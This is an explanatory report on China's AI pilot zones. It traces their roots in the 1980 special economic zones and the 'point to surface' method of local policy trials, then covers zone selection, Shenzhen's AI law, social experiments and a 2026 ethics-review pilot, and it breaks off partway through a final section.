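# China's AI pilot zones and the special economic zone model

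## Special economic zones and China's method of testing policy locally

Starting in 2019, China's Ministry of Science and Technology designated 18 cities and counties, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, as National New Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zones. The ministry asked these AI pilot zones to demonstrate uses of AI, try out policies for it and study its effects on society, so that other places could copy whatever worked. Observers compare them with the special economic zones (SEZs), where China began to test market rules in 1980, because in both programmes the government tries policies in a few places before deciding on them for the whole country.

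### The zones of 1980

In the late 1970s, state planners still decided most of what Chinese factories made and what it sold for. In April 1979, the leaders of Guangdong, the southern province that borders Hong Kong, asked the central leadership for the freedom to use their location to attract investment. Deng Xiaoping, by then the most powerful figure in the Communist Party, supported them and suggested the name "special zone". He told them that the central government had no money to give but could give them policies.

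By the end of 1980 China's leaders had chosen four sites. Shenzhen lies next to Hong Kong and Zhuhai next to Macau. Generations of emigrants had left Shantou for South-East Asia, where many had grown rich, and Xiamen, in Fujian province, faces Taiwan. Shenzhen's zone covered 327.5 square kilometres. The others were far smaller, with Xiamen's starting at 2.5 square kilometres and Shantou's at 1.6.

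The Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province, which the standing committee of China's legislature approved on 26 August 1980, set out the privileges most plainly. A foreign company could open a factory in a zone on its own or with a Chinese partner. Elsewhere it needed a partner, and China had no national law on wholly foreign-owned firms until 1986. Zone enterprises paid 15 per cent income tax, while joint ventures outside the zones paid 33 per cent. Zone enterprises also imported machinery, parts and raw materials duty-free. Land remained state property, but investors could pay a fee to use a plot for a fixed term, whereas state enterprises received land free and with no time limit. Managers in the zones hired workers on contract and could dismiss them, at a time when labour bureaux still assigned most urban workers in China to jobs for life.

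These freedoms applied only inside the zones. Zone factories were supposed to export, and a firm needed permission to sell its goods inside China and had to pay customs duty on them. From the mid-1980s a guarded fence separated the Shenzhen zone from the rest of Guangdong, and Chinese citizens from elsewhere needed a pass to cross it. In 1981 the legislature authorized Guangdong and Fujian to write their own economic regulations for the zones.

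China kept these experiments to a few small places partly to protect the state plan. In a December 1981 speech to provincial leaders, printed in *Selected Works of Chen Yun Volume III* (1999), the Party's senior economic planner, Chen Yun, said the four zones existed on a trial basis and that four were enough. He worried that foreign money circulating beside the Chinese currency would weaken it. He wanted no zone in Jiangsu, the rich province next to Shanghai, because speculators had flourished in that region before. He thought market forces should work only within the state plan. Weeks later, in a note on a bulletin about smuggling in Guangdong, Chen called for severe punishment of Party members guilty of serious economic crimes and, if necessary, the execution of the few worst offenders.

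Testing the zones in Shenzhen was less risky than in Shanghai, both financially and politically. Shanghai supplied a large share of the central government's revenue and Shenzhen supplied almost none, so a failure in Shenzhen would cost the budget little. Many in the Party also disliked the zones because they resembled the concessions that foreign powers had held in Chinese ports before 1949. Opponents who would have blocked foreign-owned factories nationwide could accept them in a fenced-off area at the far end of Guangdong. The political scientist He Donghang (2025), in *从增量主义改革到全面深化改革* ("From incrementalist reform to comprehensively deepening reform"), describes this caution as a general trait of the period, when governments carefully chose where and how to experiment so that reform stayed under control. But in 1992 Deng said that leaving Shanghai out of the first group of zones had been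 one of his big mistakes.

### Whose river, whose stones

This approach is usually summed up as "crossing the river by feeling the stones", a phrase that documented sources trace to Chen Yun, though popular accounts usually credit Deng. Chen used it in April 1950 at a meeting of the new government's cabinet, where he said that rising prices were bad but falling prices also hurt production, so it was better to feel for the stones and go steadily. He applied it to reform as a whole on 16 December 1980, at a central working conference, according to China Daily's *Dec 16-25, 1980* (2011). Chen said that reform was complicated and should begin in selected areas, with a constant review of experience.

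The official English edition translates the phrase as "cross the river cautiously", which omits the stones but keeps the meaning. *reforming rhetoric 1*, a post on the blog Shenzhen Noted, explains why this is a fair translation. The expression is a type of two-part Chinese saying in which the speaker says only the first part and the listener supplies the second, in this case "tread carefully". Chen used the motto in the speech to urge caution, though foreign writers often take it as praise of improvisation.

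Deng spoke on the last day of the conference. His text, *Implement the Policy of Readjustment, Ensure Stability and Unity* (1980), does not contain the phrase, but he began by fully agreeing with Chen's speech, which he expected to guide economic work for a long time. He wanted to test reforms to the leadership of factories and other grass-roots units at a few chosen points, and to keep the old rules in force everywhere else until new ones were ready. He would continue with the SEZs, though perhaps more slowly.

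The attribution to Deng probably grew out of that endorsement and his standing as the public face of reform. The phrase's association with his own sayings may also have helped. Shenzhen Noted lists it as one of three maxims of early reform, beside Deng's "cat theory" (it does not matter whether a cat is black or white if it catches mice) and "don't debate". Chen and Deng differed in emphasis. Chen wanted small trials that would leave the plan intact, while Deng was more willing to let a successful trial change the plan. Xi Jinping endorsed the motto in December 2012, after both men had died, and paired it with "top-level design", meaning that the centre plans reforms and steers local trials, as Xinhua reported in *以更大的政治勇气和智慧深化改革* (2013).

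### From point to surface

The motto "crossing the river by feeling the stones" leaves out how a local experiment becomes national policy. The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has given the fullest account of that process, above all in *From Local Experiments to National Policy*, a 2008 article in *The China Journal*. Party officials call it "from point to surface". The spread of family farming, the largest reform of the period, is a good example.

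China's method of testing policy locally starts with an experimental point (*shidian*), a place where officials try something new with the formal consent or quiet tolerance of their superiors. In late 1978, villagers at Xiaogang, in the poor inland province of Anhui, secretly divided their collective's land among households, although the rules forbade it. Each family would deliver a quota and keep whatever else it grew.

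Next, the trial needs a protector. Wan Li, the Party secretary of Anhui, let household farming continue, and in May 1980 Deng spoke well of its results. Heilmann considers this stage decisive. His *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), a commentary on several studies of Chinese reform, discusses research by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang on rural health care, where local initiatives made little or no progress without support from higher levels. Senior leaders can protect or stop a local innovator, and they also decide which inventions other regions hear about.

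If leaders judge that a trial serves their current priorities, officials write it up as a "model experience" for others to follow. Newspapers report it, ministries hold conferences on it, and delegations from other provinces visit. More places then adopt and adapt the policy. The centre revises its position as reports come in, and makes a national rule at the end. For example, in September 1980 a central document allowed household farming contracts in remote and poor areas. In January 1982 the Party leadership recognised the contracts as a legitimate part of the socialist economy, and by the end of 1983 nearly all rural households farmed under them.

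The SEZs contributed to the same process. On 1 December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of state land for 50 years, although the constitution then prohibited anyone from leasing or transferring land. The legislature amended the constitution the following April. Officials in most constitutional states need a law before they act, but under the point-to-surface method the practice often comes first, and lawmakers later ratify a version that has survived a local trial.

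### What the centre keeps

Heilmann's 2008 working paper *Experimentation under Hierarchy* defines the method in its title as a way of making policy that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". The centre sets the goals, and localities look for ways to meet them. Even a trial that nobody approved can pass as a search for tools for a priority in a leader's speech or a development plan. The centre then decides whether to extend the trial, put it on hold or end it.

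The two speeches of December 1980 and December 1981 show how leaders used these controls. Chen exercised control over sites when he refused Jiangsu a zone. Deng reported that more than 6,000 industrial enterprises, which produced about 60 per cent of the country's industrial output value, were trying out wider decision-making powers for their managers. He announced that no more would join in 1981, so that officials could sum up the experience first. A trial this large was a pilot mainly in the sense that the leadership could still halt it.

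Other scholars describe China as politically centralised and economically decentralised, a kind of federalism in which provinces compete for growth. Heilmann finds that split too crude, because it has produced an endless argument over whether centralisation or decentralisation matters more. He argues that the hierarchy helps make local invention useful, since a local official who solves a problem has superiors with the power to spread the solution elsewhere. He contrasts this with Soviet-type states, which were just as hierarchical but never used policy ideas from below.

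Heilmann explains the difference historically. In *The China Journal*, he traces "point to surface" back to land-reform trials in the Communists' rural bases in 1928, half a century before Deng's reforms. The Party was then a guerrilla movement with scattered territories and no settled idea of how to redistribute land. Its first land law, written in the Jinggangshan mountains that December, confiscated all land and banned its sale. A revised law of April 1929 confiscated only public land and that of landlords. In 1943 Mao Zedong made the practice an instruction, telling leading cadres to break through at one place, learn from it, and use the experience to guide the others. After 1949 the new government also began land reform in trial villages.

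The officials who ran the SEZs had therefore known the routine for most of their working lives, so it is hard to credit Deng or Western economic advice with inventing it. The longer history also includes failures. From 1964 the Party told the whole countryside to learn from Dazhai, a village in Shanxi province whose collective methods Mao had already decided to favour. Dazhai had all the outward features of a model experience, including press coverage and visiting delegations, but an unwelcome result could not have changed the policy. The reform era differed because leaders were, for a time, unsure which policies would work and willing to accept unexpected results.

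### Where local trials worked

Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) compares experimental programmes across the main fields of economic reform. It finds that large-scale trials produced learning and growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods.

The incentives help explain this pattern. An official who let a Hong Kong firm build a factory in Shenzhen got tax revenue, jobs and a growth figure to report, and perhaps personal gain for himself or his relatives. The investor also profited, so both wanted the trial to continue and spread. A village clinic costs the local government money every year, and its patients have no say in the official's promotion. Heilmann argues that local initiative is not enough for such programmes. They also need active supervision by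 society and strict enforcement by the central government, which experimentation did not provide.

State-owned enterprises fall in between. Their managers and the ministries behind them had privileges to lose, and Heilmann recounts that from 1978 to the mid-1990s, repeated trials adjusted bonuses, budgets and corporate forms without touching the firms' protected position. He accepts that this may count as waste by a narrow standard of efficiency, but argues that officials learned from the trials what restructuring would cost and that old beliefs about it weakened. The leadership knew more when it did act, but it acted under outside pressure. Heilmann links the breakthroughs of 1992–93, 1997–98 and 2001–02 to the Soviet collapse, the Asian financial crisis and China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

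That concession matters for any later programme that borrows the method, because if it took a foreign shock to turn fifteen years of trials into national reform, then experimental points can prepare a decision without bringing it about. Heilmann's evidence consists of case histories, so it cannot show how state industry would have fared with fewer trials or none. He is also wary of judging the whole system by its successful cases. He notes that the same government learned quickly in foreign trade but hardly at all in fighting corruption.

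## How the AI pilot zones are chosen and what they are asked to do

The AI pilot zones have had a written procedure for turning a local trial into a national rule almost from the start, unlike the SEZs, whose founding officials had none. The Ministry of Science and Technology set it out in the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), which it issued on 29 August 2019 to help carry out a 2017 AI plan by the State Council, China's cabinet. Beijing and Shanghai already had zones by then, so the ministry chose its first two sites before publishing any entry conditions.

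The ministry planned about 20 zones by 2023. It expected them to produce policy tools and working practices that could spread nationwide. Most would be whole cities, but the ministry also wanted a few counties, to see how AI could support rural economies.

### The four tasks

A zone's first task is to demonstrate AI in everyday use. The ministry listed fifteen fields, among them manufacturing, medical care, transport, government services and housekeeping. It assumed that large-scale use would improve the technology, so the demonstrations were mainly meant to spread its use, and cities did not have to check first whether a particular use was worthwhile.

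The second task is to try out policies. The ministry named eight subjects: opening and protecting data, applying research results, intellectual property, security management, attracting talent, finance and taxation, social security, and international cooperation. It did not say which existing rules were obstacles or what should replace them.

The third task, social experiments, comes closest to ordinary research. The ministry asked cities to run long-term studies across several disciplines and record how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations, incomes and the mix of jobs. But it did not ask them to compare places or people with and without a given AI system, or to publish what they found.

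Finally, each zone has to build AI infrastructure, such as networks, data centres, computing capacity and research platforms, and release public data in an orderly way.

### Getting in

An applicant city needs universities or institutes with strong AI research. It should, "in principle", contain a national high-tech zone or innovation demonstration zone that the central government has already recognised. Its core AI industry must exceed 5 billion yuan (about US$700 million at the time), and its related industries must exceed 20 billion. It also needs good data and computing facilities, an AI plan already in force, a dedicated AI fund, and an office or other arrangement for promoting AI. Counties can apply if they have clear advantages in AI. The ministry set no minimum industry size for them.

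Under these conditions, the trial sites are stronger than average before the trial begins (positive selection), which makes it harder to tell later what effect the title had. The ministry also wanted the zones to serve regional development plans and to include all four of China's large regions, the east, centre, west and north-east. That goal conflicted with the entry conditions because China's AI firms cluster in a few rich eastern cities.

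A city that meets the conditions writes a plan for its zone. The provincial government reviews the plan and sends it to the ministry, which asks a panel to assess it. Most panel members come from two national committees, one on AI strategy and one on AI governance, and from universities, institutes and companies. The ministry then weighs the panel's comments against the national layout and announces its decision. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing rank as provinces, so each city's government reviews its own plan before sending it to the ministry.

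After approval, the city carries out its plan and reports to the ministry by the end of each December. The ministry assesses the zone "in due course". The zone proposes measures that might work elsewhere, which the ministry summarises, refines and offers to the whole country as examples.

This turns "from point to surface" into an administrative procedure, but the ministry left some important parts open. It set no date for the assessment, no standard for success or failure, and no end date for the zones. It also included no way to take the title from a city that did badly. It required prompt publicity for new results and breakthroughs, but did not require failed trials to be reported.

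After thirteen months, the Ministry of Science and Technology replaced these rules with its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (29 September 2020). Under the new version, the zones were to solve major problems in AI science and in bringing AI to market, and to link finance with research and industry. It also added two broader aims, a "smart society" and more modern government. The target stayed at about 20 zones by 2023. The changes made the zones somewhat more like research and industrial hubs, although policy tests and social experiments remained part of the definition.

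### The 18 zones

The ministry approved seven zones in 2019. Its next four approvals, dated 23 January 2020 and published on 9 March, brought the total to 11. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the strengths that the ministry saw in these first 11 places. For the later zones, the table gives the priorities set at approval.

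| Place | Approved | Strengths or priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 20 Feb 2019 | Research institutes, many experts |
| Shanghai | 22 May 2019 | Science and education, data, openness |
| Hangzhou | 17 Oct 2019 | Academic research, industrial base |
| Hefei | 17 Oct 2019 | Speech technology, robotics |
| Shenzhen | 17 Oct 2019 | Research, talent, complete production chain |
| Tianjin | 17 Oct 2019 | Computing capacity, data |
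| Deqing County | 2 Nov 2019 | Self-driving vehicles, farming, county government |
| Chengdu | 23 Jan 2020 | Wide range of uses, science and education |
| Chongqing | 23 Jan 2020 | Manufacturing, robotics, smart city |
| Jinan | 23 Jan 2020 | Manufacturing, agriculture, transport |
| Xi'an | 23 Jan 2020 | Intelligent sensing and interaction |
| Guangzhou | 3 Sep 2020 | Health care, high-end manufacturing |
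| Wuhan | 3 Sep 2020 | Connected vehicles, manufacturing, construction |
| Suzhou | 24 Mar 2021 | Industrial robots and equipment |
| Changsha | 24 Mar 2021 | Intelligent equipment, smart factories |
| Harbin | 13 Nov 2021 | Farming, manufacturing, cold-region uses |
| Shenyang | 13 Nov 2021 | Robotics, manufacturing |
| Zhengzhou | 13 Nov 2021 | Logistics, manufacturing, precision farming |

The order of approvals shows how the ministry weighed strength in AI against regional balance. Six of the first seven places are in the east, and the other, Hefei, is close by. Three of the four places approved in January 2020 are in the west, and the north-east got its first zone only in the last round. Half of the 18 zones are in the east.

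The ministry also wanted each zone to develop its own specialty, and the approval notices reflect local circumstances. According to *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019), a notice on the city's English-language website, the ministry urged Hangzhou to lead the digital transformation of its province, Zhejiang, and to help integrate the Yangtze River Delta. From 2020 on, however, most zones' priorities included some form of manufacturing, which meant that many cities were trying similar things.

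Official counts of the zones differ slightly. In December 2021 Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told a forum that China had built 17, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). But the approvals up to 13 November add up to 18. Li may have left out Deqing, the only county among them, or a zone whose approval the ministry had not yet published.

### Chongqing's plan

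Chongqing, a large industrial municipality in the south-west, set out its programme less than five months after its approval. On 15 June 2020 Chongqing's municipal government (2020) set targets for 2022 in *重庆市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* ("Implementation plan for building Chongqing's national new generation AI innovation and development pilot zone"). It wanted a core AI industry of more than 50 billion yuan and related industries of more than 200 billion, both ten times the ministry's entry conditions. It also aimed for at least 500 high-tech AI firms, 100 major research results, 30 distinctive uses of AI and ten model projects in areas such as health care and transport.

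The plan assigned each task to a lead agency. The police would run a "traffic brain" for the hilly city, the health commission would bring AI into diagnosis and epidemic control, and the economic commission would promote smart factories. The science bureau led the policy trials and the zone as a whole. A steering group would coordinate the work, and the city promised to set up a way to evaluate it.

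In its policy trials, Chongqing would let researchers own, or use long-term, inventions they had made in their jobs at public institutions. It would give some research projects a lump sum, with fewer rules on how to spend it. Banks would lend more to technology firms based on their intellectual property, and customers could agree to buy new AI products in advance, with compensation if the purchase went wrong. The city placed its policy trials and social experiments mainly in Liangjiang New Area, a development district, so the working test site was much smaller than the municipality.

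The government wrote several pages about chips, cars, robots and software but mentioned social experiments only briefly, once among Liangjiang's duties and again in a passage on creating a good atmosphere, next to media coverage and public education. It set no numerical target for the experiments and did not say which effects of AI it would measure or how. A city could therefore report success to the ministry without learning much about how AI affects work or incomes.

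### Who pays and who is in charge now

Local governments pay most of the cost. The Ministry of Science and Technology told them to invest more and to draw in companies, and it offered support "through policies and resources" without naming a sum. Chongqing planned to share the work between the city and its districts, apply for national project money, and attract private investors and bank loans. CSET lists financial support from central and local government among the benefits of being a zone, but the guidelines gave the zones no dedicated central budget.

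The central government mainly gives the zones recognition, expert advice and publicity. Pilot zone status can also help a city get into later schemes. In August 2022 the science ministry chose ten uses of AI for national demonstration, including smart farms, ports, mines, courts and self-driving vehicles. Xinhua (2022) reported in *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* ("Science ministry supports a first group of ten AI demonstration scenarios") that the ministry relied mainly on the AI pilot zones to host the demonstrations and let the zones nominate projects.

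There is no public sign that the ministry has added a zone since November 2021, closed one or published an assessment of any. It may have considered the expansion finished, since 18 zones is close to "about 20". The cities' annual reports may contain assessments, but outsiders cannot check.

The programme still formally belongs to the science ministry, which wrote its rules and approved its members. But a government reorganisation in 2023 reduced that ministry's role in industry by moving responsibility for high-tech industrial policy and for guiding the national high-tech zones to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The reorganisation plan did not name the AI pilot zones. Since then, the more visible new work on applying AI has come from the industry ministry, which has its own zone programme.

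### The industry ministry's zones

The two programmes are easy to confuse because English-language reports often call both "pilot zones". Xinhua's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021), for example, is about the industry ministry's AI application zones. In Chinese, those are called *xiandaoqu* (leading zones), while the science ministry's AI pilot zones are called *shiyanqu* (experimental zones).

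The industry ministry's first AI application zones were Shanghai's Pudong New Area, Shenzhen, and one zone shared by Jinan and Qingdao. In February 2021 it added Beijing, Tianjin's Binhai New Area, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. All of these cities except Qingdao also had an AI pilot zone. But an AI application zone could cover a single district, as in Shanghai and Tianjin, or join two cities.

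The programmes also have different purposes. According to *合肥获批建设国家人工智能产业创新应用先导区* ("Hefei wins approval to build a national AI industry innovation and application zone"; Anhui Caijing Wang, 2026), the industry ministry's programme is meant to put AI to work in the rest of the economy by opening up places to use it and helping new products reach the market. It is also meant to produce experience for others to copy, which overlaps with the science ministry's demonstrations and policy trials. Long-term studies of how AI changes society are distinctive to the AI pilot zones.

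This second programme is still growing. Hefei joined in August 2026 and Chongqing in September, and both already had AI pilot zones. By October there were 18 AI application zones, according to Zhu Jiang and Sun Jiwei (2026) in *覆盖1000余个场景 工信部发布人工智能“产业导航图”* ("Industry ministry publishes an AI 'industry map' covering more than 1,000 uses"). The two ministries now have the same number of zones, though not in all the same places. Nanjing, for example, has an AI application zone but no AI pilot zone. Some provinces also award similar titles. Jiangxi gave one to Jiujiang in autumn 2026, as Xia Xiao and Zhu Xiwei (2026) reported in *九江市获评江西省人工智能创新应用先导区* ("Jiujiang named a Jiangxi provincial AI application zone").

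Chongqing's second title, as an AI application zone, shows how hard it is to separate the programmes' results. Liang Haonan (2026), in *再添“国字号”招牌！* ("Another national title"), an article on the city's official news site, lists the city's earlier AI achievements. Fifty-one government bodies could use its AI model for city management, and a traffic system covered more than 3,000 junctions. The city had also won 46 national AI research projects with more than 1.65 billion yuan in central government funding. Liang presents this record as the foundation for the new zone and does not mention the AI pilot zone, under which Chongqing had planned much of the same work in 2020.

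The industry ministry's other tools include a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan and matchmaking events that brought together more than 5,000 companies, according to Zhu and Sun. The ministry also launched a programme for ethics review of AI in 2026, according to Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026) ("AI ethics review and service programme begins"). The central government has also set up testing bases where companies can try AI products before selling them widely. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设* ("Build AI application testing bases well"), Xu Mengzhou and Pan Jiadong (2026) warn that these bases already have overlapping functions and unclear ways of earning money. They advise places with weak industries to use a neighbour's base before building their own.

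### The comparison with SEZs

Officials describe the AI pilot zones as local experiments. China Daily's *人工智能创新发展试验区 AI innovative development pilot zones* (2020), a short explainer, uses the familiar phrase *xianxing xianshi*, "go first and try first". But SEZs do not appear in the science ministry's 2019 guidelines, Chongqing's plan or the remarks by Li Meng that Xinhua reported. In these sources, at least, officials leave the comparison with SEZs to outside observers.

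China's leaders put the first SEZs in places where a failure would do the state little harm, while the science ministry required AI pilot zones to have a strong industry already. Jiangsu, which Chen Yun had refused an SEZ, got an AI pilot zone in Suzhou in 2021. AI pilot zones can also be much larger. Chongqing covers about 82,000 square kilometres, some 250 times the area of Shenzhen's fenced SEZ, and has no border separating the trial from ordinary life.

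An SEZ also gave companies different rules, with the approval of national lawmakers. The science ministry's guidelines do not set tax rates or suspend any laws. A city can offer money and change its own rules, but it must go to another ministry or the national legislature for anything beyond its powers. Shenzhen is partly an exception, because it could use its old SEZ lawmaking powers to pass AI regulations.

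The SEZs were set up mainly to attract foreign investors. For the AI pilot zones, international cooperation is one of eight subjects for policy trials. In its plan, Chongqing hoped the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix and the Austrian company AT&S would expand production there. It also wanted software under Chinese control and operating systems that ran on Chinese chips, so it was trying to attract foreign firms while depending on them less. Some of the more outward-looking trials now take place in five of China's free-trade zones instead. These zones are testing rules for moving AI data across borders and for getting countries to accept each other's product checks, according to Yicai's *我国在5个自贸试验区开展人工智能标准化自主开放试点* (2026) ("China begins AI standards trials in five free-trade zones").

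The AI pilot zones were also less contentious than the SEZs, which raised the question of whether a socialist country could use market rules at all. In 2019, the leadership already agreed that China should have an AI industry. Chongqing's trial of inventors' rights touched on who owns public property, but most of the city's other measures aimed to make it easier for AI firms to get money, staff and customers. The harder questions, such as who may use personal data and who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, involve national law.

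On paper, policies tested in the AI pilot zones have a clearer route to national use than those tested in the SEZs had. Shenzhen held its land auction before the law allowed it. An AI pilot zone is supposed to send its proposals to the science ministry, which can recommend them to other cities but cannot make rules for courts, hospitals or tax offices. Successes can be hard to copy even when nobody objects. In October 2026, Zhu and Sun reported experts' complaints that some companies were following AI fashions blindly, that projects duplicated one another and that good results in one factory were hard to reproduce in another.

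## What the zones have tested and how results become national rules

Shenzhen's AI law has had more time to spread than any other trial. The city's lawmakers passed it on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November as the first Chinese law devoted to the AI industry.

### Shenzhen's AI law

Most of the law's 73 articles promote the industry. City agencies must take the lead in using AI products and regularly publish lists of tasks for which they want AI, according to CSET's English translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022). Article 44 lets companies try out low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. The permission does not cover anything that involves national security, the public interest or people's physical safety.

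The lawmakers also told the city to regulate AI according to risk. High-risk uses require an advance assessment and a warning of their dangers. For low- and medium-risk uses, it is enough to disclose information beforehand and let the authorities follow up later. The lawmakers left the city government to define "high risk" and set up an AI ethics committee. They banned several practices, such as discriminating against users by race or sex and using people's habits to overcharge them, but added no new penalties. Offenders are liable under existing national laws on privacy, security and consumer rights.

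Shenzhen had been an AI pilot zone since 2019, but its power to pass this law came from its older status as an SEZ. In the explanation published with the law, officials wrote that they were using "special economic zone legislation" to run trials in AI. They cited an October 2020 plan in which the central leadership told Shenzhen to take the lead in AI, self-driving vehicles and other new fields. They mentioned the AI pilot zone only as something the law would support.

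The wording of Article 1 supports this. In the Chinese text, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), Shenzhen's lawmakers based their rules on the "basic principles" of national law, the usual formula for SEZ legislation. Since 1992 Shenzhen has had the power to depart from the details of national law if it keeps to those principles. Shanghai's lawmakers passed a similar law on 22 September 2022, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* ("Shanghai regulations on promoting the AI industry"), and based it on national laws without that qualification. CSET's translation of the Shenzhen law leaves out "basic principles", so English readers cannot see the difference.

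Shanghai passed an AI law without SEZ powers, so Shenzhen would have needed them only for rules that went beyond national law. Article 44 is the most likely example, though the official explanation does not identify any such rules.

Other places have since copied parts of both laws. *AI立法地方探路* ("Local governments scout the way for AI legislation"), an article by Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling (2026) in Xinhua's magazine *Outlook Weekly*, describes a second wave of local AI laws. By mid-October 2026, drafts from Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading. Guangzhou's draft was close to its third reading, and Guangdong and Hangzhou had asked the public for comments. Nanjing, Wuxi and Xiamen do not have AI pilot zones, so a city can draft such a law without one.

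The new drafts keep the division between high-risk and other uses, and some go further. Shenzhen had told companies to explain algorithms of public importance in terms ordinary people could understand, while Jiangsu's draft would let affected people demand an explanation of decisions in fields such as health care, finance and the courts. Hangzhou's would stop employers from using AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

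Shenzhen's legislature also reviewed how the city's law was working and found that agencies were sometimes better at publishing lists of AI uses than at putting those uses into practice. The city took up the legislature's recommendations in later policies. Most of the new drafts still require such lists, but Xiamen would also send AI advisers to work on site with organisations that need help.

China still has no comprehensive national AI law, although the government is preparing one, and the lawyers and officials *Outlook Weekly* interviewed expect the local laws to serve as a reference for it. The available evidence also doesn't link any narrower national rule to Shenzhen. The European Commission proposed risk levels for the EU in April 2021, before Shenzhen adopted them, so their use in a national rule would not by itself show Shenzhen's influence.

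Local rules also draw on national policy. In 2022, the science ministry and five other central bodies encouraged lists of AI uses, and Shenzhen made such lists a legal requirement the same year. Much of the safety content in the new drafts, such as registering algorithms and labelling AI-generated material, comes from rules that national ministries had already issued.

### Social experiments

One of the tasks the science ministry gave the AI pilot zones was to run AI social experiments, and Shenzhen's lawmakers also wrote this task into Article 67. The city's science officials must study the effects the ministry had listed, as well as people's state of mind and social fairness.

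The term "experiment" is used loosely here, because neither the ministry nor Shenzhen's lawmakers required comparisons with similar places that don't use AI. If a hospital's doctors start working shorter hours after it introduces an AI system for reading scans, researchers can't tell whether the system was the cause without knowing what happened to working hours in similar hospitals that don't have it. The ministry and the lawmakers also didn't require the findings, including any about jobs, to be published, although Article 62 requires the industry bureau to report publicly every year on its AI industry plan.

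The central government later wrote a general procedure for these studies. On 10 June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the national market regulator issued guidelines on standards for an "intelligent society". SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarised them in an article. The regulators sorted uses of AI into three levels and named effects to look for at each:

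| Level | Examples | Effects to study |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Self-driving cars, smart homes, automated customer service | Mental health, behaviour, values, relationships |
| Organisations | Education, health care, finance | Workflows, division of responsibilities, ways of operating |
| Society | Digital government, smart cities, emergency management | Public services, emergency response, public participation |

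A social experiment has three phases: organising it, measuring its effects, and feeding the results back. The people running it decide which effects matter, observe them, work out what problems these pose for government, and propose solutions or technical standards.

The list is more detailed than the science ministry's, but the effects SESEC reports do not include incomes or employment, which the ministry asked the AI pilot zones in 2019 to study. For example, self-driving cars are listed under effects on individuals, although they could also put taxi drivers out of work.

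The regulators assigned this method to a separate set of places, the national bases for intelligent social governance. Social experiments have become national practice in that officials now have a common procedure for them. It is much harder to show that anyone's results influenced that procedure. SESEC does not credit any part of the guidelines to a finding from an AI pilot zone, and the three phases are general enough that officials could have written them without one.

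### The ethics-review pilot

For ethics review, the national rule came before the local trial. The industry ministry and nine other agencies adopted trial measures on 20 March 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026), and released them in April. An earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other organisations that develop AI to set up an ethics committee or pay an outside one.

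Three kinds of work need an additional expert review, according to *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026). The first is combining people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, mental states or health, which presumably includes some brain implants. The second is developing algorithms that can sway public opinion, and the third is building highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake.

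On 9 May the industry ministry announced a pilot to put the measures into practice. It would begin in provinces with AI application zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan, which left little time to look for cities with unusual ideas.

SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes the trial, which ran from 1 June to 30 November. Cities had to build ethics committees and review centres, which would also serve organisations without a committee of their own. They were to apply existing guidelines to real AI projects and help turn whatever worked into technical standards. The ministry wanted the programme to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. It would check progress monthly and evaluate the cities' final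 reports. Regions that did well could expect publicity, favourable policies and money.

Provincial authorities also had to arrange at least three expert reviews of high-risk work, and the ministry planned to use the experience to update its list of what counts as high-risk. This gives local results a direct way to change a national rule, which neither Shenzhen's law nor the social experiments provided. But three reviews would cover each kind of high-risk work only once in a province. A single case might expose a badly worded rule, but it would not show whether reviewers in different cities treat similar projects alike.

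The ministry said little about results during the trial. Vice-minister Xin Guobin discussed the ministry's AI plans at a press conference on 26 August (*Chengdu Shangbao*, 2026). The ministry said it was organising ethics reviews in several cities, but Jiang Huizi's (2026) report for *Beijing News* includes no city names or findings. Before the trial was half over, the ministry's research institute was preparing a national centre to carry out reviews and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

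The AI researcher Zeng Tieyong, interviewed in China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026), expects the pilot to produce ways of governing AI that the whole country can copy. It may well do so, but the cities were testing how to carry out ethics review after the ministry had decided that China should have it. So far, the evidence shows a national rule changing local practice. If local results also change national rules, the changes would most likely appear in the new standards or the revised list of high-risk work.

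### Experimenting on orders

The ethics-review pilot closely resembles a pattern that the political scientists Tsai and Lin (2022) describe in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*. In Heilmann's account, local trials supply models that the centre then spreads across the country. Tsai and Lin argue that Xi Jinping's government has added a further stage, which officials call "nationwide coordinated work". In this stage, the centre issues a policy and gives each province a direction, the provinces adapt the policy, and the centre revises it based on their reports.

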